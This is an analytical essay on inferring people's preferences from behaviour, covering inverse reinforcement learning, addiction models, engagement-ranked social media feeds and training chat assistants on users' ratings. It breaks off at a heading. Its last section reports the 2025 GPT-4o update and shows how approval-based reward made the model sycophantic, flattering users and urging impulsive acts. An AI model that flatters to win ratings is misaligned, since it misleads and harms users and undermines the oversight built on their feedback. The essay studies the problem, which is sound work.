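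Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to infer their preferences. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

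Without some assumption about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour anyway. The possible harm is large, because whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, it falls short under some reward function by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity can rule out the absurd explanations. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any explanation that fits must be enough to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum. In the first, the man values nothing and follows a routine. In the second, he values doing exactly what he does and is perfectly rational.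 In the third, he hates exactly what he does and always picks the worst option.

A believable explanation probably needs a longer program because it must specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the program would be longer but do not prove it. They also accept that program length depends on the programming language, so their results apply only to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

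Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even settle whether the man is for or against the drug. In one explanation, the drug is worth −1.4 and the cue adds a push. If we change the reward to +1.4 and add a rule that he pursues the opposite of what he values, the two changes cancel out. His behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. The proofs assume that a person always does the same thing in the same situation, but this reasoning also applies to the man's percentages.

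More data can solve an older and milder problem, which is that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of each action's probability is always a reward function that fits. For the man with the cue present, this gives about −0.1 for using and −2.3 for abstaining, a difference of 2.2. In tasks with several steps, such a function can fit perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour when circumstances change. Watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify one reward function, give or take a constant. But this works only if the observer is right about how the person turns rewards into choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises because the observer does not know that.

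A model can fit a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the noisy-choice model can explain any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, but the reward it implies may not be the person's real one.

Asking the man what he wants would be sensible, but his answer is also behaviour, so we have to assume that he is sincere and that his calm judgement should count for more than his actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think people share many of them, which is why we often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. They also cite evidence that what people say they value can change with the order of the questions.

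### Models of biased choosers

Several researchers have tried to separate values from mistakes by specifying what kinds of mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, were concerned about people like a daily smoker who regrets smoking and wants to quit. A model might predict his behaviour well and still get his values wrong.

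Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply at first and more gradually as the delay grows. If we divide each reward by one plus the delay in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

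Evans and colleagues applied the model to an imaginary diner who ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The diner took a long route to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The model put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 0.59, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. A model that didn't allow for this kind of inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. When the researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the diner preferred the café.

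The margin of error on that figure was 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. The model's agreement with human judges shows only that its assumptions about temptation match theirs. Under those assumptions, the diner's possible mistakes come from a short list, and her true preference is the one she would have without discounting. Discounting alone could not explain the behaviour of the hypothetical drug user, who can get the drug just as quickly with or without the cue.

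In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the economists Bernheim and Rangel propose that addicted people often use drugs by mistake, that past use makes them more sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and that addicted people understand this and try to manage it. In the 2002 version of the model, a person in a "cold" state weighs every option and consequence, including the risk of future lapses. A cue can put her in a "hot" state, in which she always takes the drug, whatever her preferences are.

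A simplified version of this model also fits the invented record. Suppose the man always uses the drug when hot and uses it 20 per cent of the time when cold, and the cue makes him hot 87.5 per cent of the times he meets it. He then uses the drug on 90 per cent of those occasions, 87.5 per cent because he is hot and 2.5 per cent (20 per cent of the remaining 12.5) while cold. His preference is −1.4 whether he is hot or cold.

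An experiment with prices could test this version against the constant push of 3.6. Suppose the price rises enough to lower the man's reward from using by 1 unit. If the cue adds a constant push, the difference falls from 2.2 to 1.2, and he uses about 77 per cent of the time when a cue is present. If the cue makes him hot, he mostly ignores the price and still uses about 89 per cent of the time. But a rational man whose reward depends on the cue would also drop to 77 per cent. The experiment could show what kind of push the cue gives, if it gives one, but not whether the cue pushes him or changes what he values.

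Bernheim and Rangel's model adds the assumption that cues change how the brain frames a decision but not the underlying preferences, as their draft *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002) states explicitly. They have evidence for this. Addicted people sometimes describe a choice as a mistake while they are making it. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day in an attempt to do so, but only 4.7 per cent managed more than three months. Recovering addicts are also less likely to give in to a strong craving, at least for a while, if someone reminds them of harms they already know about.

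The effect of reminders is the best of this evidence, because a fully rational person would gain nothing from hearing what she already knows. It suggests that attention affects drug use separately from information. It does not prove that preferences stay fixed when a cue appears, because a cue could easily change both attention and preferences.

### Recent models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model, which uses one reward function for everyone but lets the number of steps a person plans ahead change with the situation. For 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road, it predicted 65 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 55 per cent for a standard method. For 47 people driving on a simulated highway, it predicted 72 per cent correctly, compared with 63 per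 cent.

This idea could be useful for addiction, since a cue might make the man plan only an hour ahead. But the model assumes that the reward stays the same. If the cue made the drug more rewarding, the model could misclassify the change as short-sightedness. Its better predictions do not rule out this error, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour.

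Other people choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that her average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for her, but cannot reliably learn how much better it is. Recovering the size of the rewards requires the stronger assumption that her own estimates approach the true values and that she chooses by the noisy-choice formula.

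Under both assumptions, experience improves choices, but Bernheim and Rangel assume nearly the opposite about addictive drugs. If the man took the drug more often each year, a system built on Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumptions would infer that he was learning how good it was for him.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid specifying the mistakes. They train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it learns to infer the reward from new behaviour of the same kind. In simulated robot tasks, it worked about as well as the examples allowed, even when the behaviour was very poor. But the method needs examples for which the true reward is already known. Researchers can provide these for a robot arm because they set its reward, whereas an addicted person's true reward is in dispute.

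Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a proof that a method which wrongly assumes noisy choice finds the best action only for people who take that action more often than any other. In the invented record, the man takes the drug nine times in ten when the cue is present. If he would be better off abstaining, the method will get this wrong however much data it has.

Designers of treatment software usually avoid the problem by choosing the goal themselves. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) describes systems that earn reward when patients relapse less or stay abstinent. Choosing that goal is also a normative assumption, but patients and doctors can see it and argue about it. The review also lists better engagement as a possible reward, but engagement is harder to justify as a goal in itself.

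### What the man's choices track

The man's choices reflect decision utility, the weight each option carries when he acts. Decision utility combines incentive salience (the pull of the cue), habit and considered desire. A habit is a learned routine that a situation triggers without the person weighing the outcome. His considered desires might include wanting the drug because he believes it will help him relax, or wanting to be fit for work the next day.

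The 3.6, which is the part that depends on the cue, could reflect more than incentive salience. A cue can also set off a habit or change a considered desire, for example if the man knows that his friend brings a purer supply. The −1.4 could also combine several influences, since habits and weaker cues could affect him when he is alone. More detailed records might separate some of these influences. For example, if the drug stopped working, his considered desire for it should fade as soon as he realised this, while a habit might continue for some time.

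### The case for choice data

One advantage of choices over statements is that they are harder to fake. Someone who spends money and an afternoon getting a drug has given up other things for it, whereas people can claim to want something without giving up anything. The choice may not be a considered one, but it is hard to explain as an attempt to please an interviewer.

Choices are also plentiful. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers have little reason to regret the routes they prefer, so their choices probably differ little from what they endorse. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which studies how people treat each other in economic games, goes further and argues that the values behind a choice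 can be inferred from the choice. This is more plausible for such games than for a drug user's decision during a craving.

Finally, inferring values from people's choices respects their right to run their own lives. A system that can dismiss any choice as a mistake could override almost anyone, and its designers might mistake their own tastes for the user's true values. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves consider revealed preference an acceptable approximation in many cases.

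Addicted people keep some control over their choices. Gene Heyman, of Boston College, argues that they can still say no, and cites research in which most quit by about 30, usually without professional help. Bernheim and Rangel accept that users respond to prices, and mention evidence that people smoke less when they expect cigarettes to become more expensive. Lewis (2011) replies to Heyman that a choice model is unconvincing if it ignores the brain, though he does not think neuroscience has to treat addiction as a disease. The two positions are compatible if drug users make real choices but the strength of their urge to use varies with the cues around them.

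Choice data can also include attempts at self-control, like blocking an app. Some people with alcohol problems take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. Someone who takes it each morning accepts that risk to guard against his own later craving. Counting that choice alongside his drinks would give a fairer picture of his values, but would not show which choice should prevail when they conflict.

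## Feeds ranked by engagement and feeds ranked by what users say they value

The company behind a video app knows which clips people watch, skip and share, and it can change the feed to see how they respond. It also has to choose what to show. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, some 42 million people use X, formerly Twitter, each day and create about 400 million posts, of which each person reads only a few hundred. Platforms earn money from advertising, so they want people to stay entertained. They can't measure how entertaining each post will be, so they rank posts by predicted engagement.

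### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform whose owners want to make users happy but can observe only how long users stay. They model each user as having an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and judge the user's welfare by system 2 alone.

Each item in the feed is worth v on average to the user while she still wants to watch. After each one, she wants another with probability q, and once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. With every item she also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. An item appeals to system 1 with probability p, in which case she goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

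A session therefore has two parts. In the first, she watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, she has had enough but continues for as long as the items appeal to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each. So

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user relies on System 2 to decide whether to open the app, and she opens it only if she expects to gain from the visit.

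Suppose a clip is worth 2 to the woman in bed while she is interested, and the sleep she gives up for it is worth 1. If q is 0.8, she wants five clips on average. If p is 0.5, she watches one more than she wants, so her net utility is 5 − 1 = 4. The table shows what happens if the company changes the feed.

| Feed | q | p | Average clips watched | Her average net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
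| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (a visit would cost her 4) |

The second and third feeds both lengthen her sessions from six clips to nine. One makes her much better off and the other takes away three-quarters of what she gained from the app, but the company sees the same increase in viewing. If the company kept raising p in small steps, her sessions would grow to ten clips, and the app would then be worth nothing to her overall. After the next step she would stop using it. The model could explain why someone who spends hours on a platform suddenly deletes her account.

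### When longer sessions mean happier users

More tempting content is often better content too. Suppose the value of each clip rises as the company raises p, with v = 2 + p. If q is 0.8 and W is 1, the woman's net utility climbs from 5 when p is 0 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9. Her sessions get longer throughout, so a company that lengthened them would help her at first and harm her later.

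Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed is close to the best one if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, suppose W is 1, p never exceeds 0.05, v is always within 0.05 of 2, and sessions on the best feed last five items. A user who gets the most engaging feed instead loses at most about 0.6 out of a utility of roughly 5.

The condition about value matters even for someone who never acts on impulse. Suppose a man wants to learn to mend a dripping tap. One feed has clear videos with an average value of 3 and a q of 0.5, so he watches two and gains (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. Another spreads the instructions over more videos, with an average value of 1.5 and a q of 0.8, so he watches five and gains only (1.5 − 1) × 5 = 2.5. The longer session leaves him less happy because he has to watch more videos to get what he came for. In this model, the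 most engaging feed can be worse for the user only if it is more moreish or if it holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items.

A platform could look for signs of moreishness in other behaviour. If sessions get longer but fewer people open the app, the content may be getting harder to leave and less worth visiting. If the platform inserts a pause and many people leave at once, they had probably already had enough. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Each of these inferences depends on an assumption about what the design change does to people, which the platform cannot confirm from the data alone.

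The model also simplifies users by assuming that they can correctly estimate how much a visit will be worth and that past viewing doesn't change how strongly the feed attracts them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes what a person gets from later use.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

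Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed than with the chronological one. Yet users rated the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a slightly useful guide to what people said they wanted to see overall, but a poor one for political tweets.

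Users' reported feelings don't clearly favour either feed. The engagement-ranked tweets made them angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest among the roughly twenty they had seen. It contained less anger and hostility between political groups than the engagement-ranked feed, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. Users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if there had been any to choose from, but the pool was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking. Still, the result suggests that what people say they want can be as partisan as what they click on. Rating twenty tweets quickly also involves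 little reflection, so each rating is closer to a considered desire than to an endorsed want.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the broader values of 715 American users of X in late 2024. They used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. The accounts that people followed mostly expressed values like their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those accounts' posts, the algorithm promoted values that correlated with the users' own at −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

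The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly matched them at all, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more of these posts.

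They have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, a platform could bring its feed closer to users' values just by giving replies less weight. However, someone who argues with a post she hates may be acting on her values and may stand by her decision to reply, so a mismatch between the post's values and hers does not show that she regrets seeing it.

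### Actual and ideal preferences

People often want to read one thing but wish they wanted to read another. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built a recommender for each kind of preference. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They then used these answers to train models that predict both preferences from a person's reactions to other articles.

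In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one article recommendation, based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences or chance. They could accept it or choose a random article instead, but everyone then had to read the recommended one. The table compares the two personalised recommenders for the 2,504 people for whom they would have picked different articles. All ratings use seven-point scales.

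| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The recommender for actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal, while the one for ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips. People given ideal-preference recommendations also said they would pay about 19 per cent more for the service. A company that looked only at clicks would choose the actual-preference recommender, and so would a hedonist who cared only about enjoying the reading. Someone who thought endorsement mattered most would probably choose the ideal-preference one.

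The experiment was large, and Khambatta and colleagues preregistered their predictions, but it covered only one article per person. Participants said they would pay or come back, but nobody checked whether they did. Some may have reported feeling better off because finance tips are supposed to make people better off. The "actual" recommender learned from people's answers about what they wanted to read, so it differed from a commercial feed trained on clicks.

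### System 1 and incentive salience

System 1 and incentive salience are different, although both can keep people doing something against their better judgement. The people who got the more tempting articles also enjoyed them more, so their choices seem to have followed felt liking. Their conflict was between what they liked and what they approved of, while rats that "want" a painful rod are drawn to something they don't like.

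Kleinberg and colleagues use "system 1" only as a label for whatever makes a user continue without deciding to. This could be incentive salience, a habit of swiping, or a clip so funny that the user doesn't think about the time. In their basic model, the impulse depends on the item the user has just watched, not on a cue for the next one, such as a thumbnail. Their extended model, in which users choose among several previews, is closer to incentive salience because the previews can trigger system 1.

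How strongly a cue attracts a person also depends on the state of their brain and body. The same thumbnail may attract the woman more when she is stressed, just as the salt lever attracted rats that were short of sodium. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, p is fixed for a given feed, but to represent incentive salience it would have to vary from one evening to the next.

Incentive salience does not always conflict with what people endorse on reflection. Someone can feel a strong pull towards a lecture that she is glad to watch, so a feed that removed everything with a strong pull would remove some of what people endorse.

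These differences affect what would help. Hiding thumbnails might weaken a cue-triggered pull, and a pause might interrupt a habit. If people are staying because they enjoy the clips, either measure could reduce their enjoyment, and the designers would need to show that the benefit to users outweighed that loss.

### Limits that people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied attempts at self-control among about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily time limits for other apps. Changes to these limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit they had reached.

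Without being paid to do so, 78 per cent of participants set limits that restricted their use. Time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks, so they weren't saying they wanted to use their phones less only to please the researchers.

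The researchers paid some participants, chosen at random from both those with the limits and those without, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used these apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps forms a habit that takes weeks to fade. Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use. *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, a policy brief by the same team (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), puts the figure at about one-third.

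The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how well the limits work. The participants had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use. Even if the figure is right, people would still choose to spend about two-thirds of that time, and a company that ignored engagement would also discard evidence about those choices.

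Paying people to cut down improved an overall index of their well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Both the payments and the limits brought people's screen time closer to what they considered ideal, so the benefits were clearer for endorsement than for felt liking.

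### Changing the ranking for months

A feed that people approve of in a survey might bore them after a few weeks, so longer field tests are valuable. The largest recent one, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension either applied one of five new rankings to a user's feed or left it unchanged. Some of the rankings promoted posts that were constructive or likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable sources.

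Averaged over the five rankings, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. All these changes were tiny, perhaps partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers. The increase on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximise even the time people spend there, so a less divisive feed need not reduce engagement.

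However, users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the ranking that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The researchers had chosen rankings they thought would be good for society, and what is good for society may not be what each user values.

Asking users what they want to see can modestly improve their feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about this and built feeds from their answers. Participants approved of 56 per cent of the posts in these feeds, compared with 50 per cent in an ordinary one, and disapproved of 22 per cent instead of 28. Other participants filled in a structured specification of their preferences themselves, and their feeds were not reliably better than the ordinary one, perhaps because people need help to work out what they want from a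 feed.

### Return visits

Some researchers hope to infer what people value from behaviour alone, by measuring a better behaviour. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes using return visits. The idea, developed at Meta, is that a session that was merely hard to leave may bring someone back soon afterwards, but a useful session will keep bringing them back for longer.

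They model the rate at which a person visits as

rate now = base rate + the sum, over past visits, of a₁b₁ exp(−b₁t) + a₂b₂ exp(−b₂t)

Here t is the time since a visit, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the visit's impulsive appeal and its usefulness encourage her to return, and b₁ and b₂ set how quickly each effect fades. In the simulations, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1, so one unit of time after a visit, about 2 per cent of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37 per cent of the useful one. The method estimates two sets of tastes by comparing what she saw on each visit with when she came back. The platform then ranks items by the tastes behind the effect that fades more slowly.

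Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds. The proof also requires that what a person sees does not depend on when she visited before, a condition that feeds that respond to past use could easily break. They tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. It found the most useful items, but ranking by a mixture of both tastes gave users only about half as much utility when the tastes were even slightly opposed. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate the two tastes.

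The proof shows only that the method can separate a fast effect from a slow one. Treating the slow effect as usefulness is an assumption about people, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The habits Allcott's team measured lasted for weeks, and the sensitisation some drugs cause can last for months or years. If craving or habit fades slowly, the method will record it as utility and recommend more of whatever caused it.

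People may also open an app because of an urge. In Ihssen and Wadsley's survey, people with stronger urges checked their main account more often, but those who enjoyed it more did not. This also casts doubt on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that system 2 decides whether to start a session, since a notification can lead a user to open the app before thinking about it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A man who fixes his tap after watching two good videos may not come back for a year, and his absence would count against the videos even though they were exactly what he needed.

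Agarwal and colleagues accept that people might keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet, and they leave long-term addictive behaviour out of their model. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together, so return visits could still be a better guide than session length for most people. A platform could test whether return visits reflect utility by switching off notifications for a random group of users. If their visits dropped sharply and few missed the app, notifications had probably been causing many of the visits. But the company would need a survey to find out whether people missed it.

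### The case for engagement and the trouble with surveys

Platforms have far more engagement data than survey answers. Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions, but received only 3,739 responses to their final survey. A platform choosing among millions of posts for each person can ask her about only a few. Engagement, like other choices, is also harder to fake than a stated interest in foreign policy. And it does reflect something people value. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, the articles people were more likely to choose were also the ones they enjoyed more.

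Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' survey answers and include the predictions in their rankings, and that this can improve retention. Prediction lets a company apply a small number of survey answers to all its users, but the predictions may be wrong for people who don't answer surveys, who may differ from those who do.

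People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. Someone who says she wants more serious reporting may sincerely endorse that but struggle to act on it, or she may just think it is the right thing to say. Of the people who received a recommendation based on their ideal preferences, 60 per cent turned it down. A user gains nothing from a feed of articles she admires but never opens. Allcott's limits are more convincing than what people say they want, because people gave up money and access to their apps to get those limits.

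A feed can also change the values its users state. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues assigned users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed. Moving people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect. A survey taken after such a change would partly measure the ranking's effect on people's views, and switching back to the old feed might not undo that effect.

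Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement can be trusted, which requires far fewer responses than using surveys to rank every post. A platform could ask a sample of users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rose with length at first and then fell, the content would probably be both valuable and moreish, and the platform could help people stop sooner. But a rating given afterwards measures remembered utility, which in Kahneman's studies depended very little on how long an experience lasted. If the last clip made her laugh, the woman in bed might give a high rating to an hour she mostly hadn't enjoyed.

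## Training chat assistants on users' ratings of single answers

To find out which answers people value, the makers of a chat assistant can either ask raters to compare two answers or count how often users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings avoid one weakness of engagement as a signal, because someone who keeps reading against her better judgement can still press thumbs-down.

### From a rating to a trained model

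Engineers first train a language model to predict text from a huge body of writing, then train it on examples of good answers, and finally on feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the scores come from people's comparisons, engineers usually fit a reward model to those comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, then use its scores to train the language model. They call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback.

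Engineers also penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, give the general solution to this trade-off. For single answers it reduces to

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/α)

where r is the answer's score and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60 times in 100, which gives a difference in r of about 0.41. If the model originally wrote each answer half the time, it will flatter 60 per cent of the time when α is 1, 84 per cent when α is 0.25 and 98 per cent when α is 0.1. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a nearly constant habit in the assistant, even though 40 ratings in 100 went the other way.

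### What a rating records

A thumbs-up does not record why the user gave it. Suppose a man shouts at his sister for arriving late to a family lunch, then asks an assistant whether he was wrong. The assistant says that his frustration was understandable and that she owes him an apology, and he presses thumbs-up. He may have enjoyed hearing that he was right (felt liking), expected the advice to end the quarrel (predicted utility), or concluded on reflection that the answer was fair.

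Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by predicting where it will lead and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. Their training method, which builds in this assumption, did better on tests of mathematics and human preference. These results show that the assumption is useful, but not that raters think this way.

Some raters also try to teach the system they are rating. In experiments cited by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgements to instil a norm in it. The paper's own experiments show that how researchers ask for a preference can change which preference they get.

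Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. Paths can be compared by the points collected along them, called partial return, or by regret, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available.

For example, suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. One path goes three moves towards it and collects nothing, for −3 points. The other goes three moves away and picks up two coins, for −1. The second path has the higher partial return. But the vehicle can still finish with 44 points in total after the first path and only 40 after the second, so the first has lower regret.

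When the screen displayed each path's partial return, people's choices fitted the partial return model better than a control group's did. When it displayed regret, their choices fitted the regret model better. The researchers had not told anyone to use the figures. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had similar effects, although people who learned to calculate regret did not keep doing so in a new game, perhaps because the task had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant for some models and settings but not others.

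Everyone in a given game had learned the same point values, so these differences came from how people used those values to answer. The experiments used games, not chat, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two models mostly coincide when training treats each answer as a single step. The difference between the models would matter more for ratings of long conversations. Still, a company that asks "Which answer do you prefer?" might get different data if it asked which one will help more.

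The timing of the rating also matters because the man can immediately rate how the answer feels, but he can only guess whether it was good advice until he has spoken to his sister.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered or agreed with users in ways that made it less accurate or harmed their interests. According to OpenAI, it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

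OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

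An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a candid one on the main signal and 3 points above it on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the flattering answer loses by 0.6 points (−0.9 + 0.3). If the main signal's share falls to 70 per cent and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points (−0.7 + 0.9).

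Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, and the results looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

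The only warning came from staff employed to talk to the model and judge its behaviour. Some said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions and released the update because users had responded well.

The user trial was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of approval the model had just been trained to win. If thumbs ratings reward flattery, a model trained on them will flatter more and then score well in a trial that counts those ratings. The testers' unease provided less evidence, but they were applying a different standard.

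Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. In a shorter post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in future. That should help with advice that people soon regret, but it may not help if a user stays satisfied because the assistant has persuaded him that he is always right.

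OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The company changed several things at once and did not report how the model behaved with each change removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The first post also describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, which suggests that what was new was its use as a separate reward signal. User feedback still had some use, since it was among the evidence OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem.

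### Flattering answers in experiments

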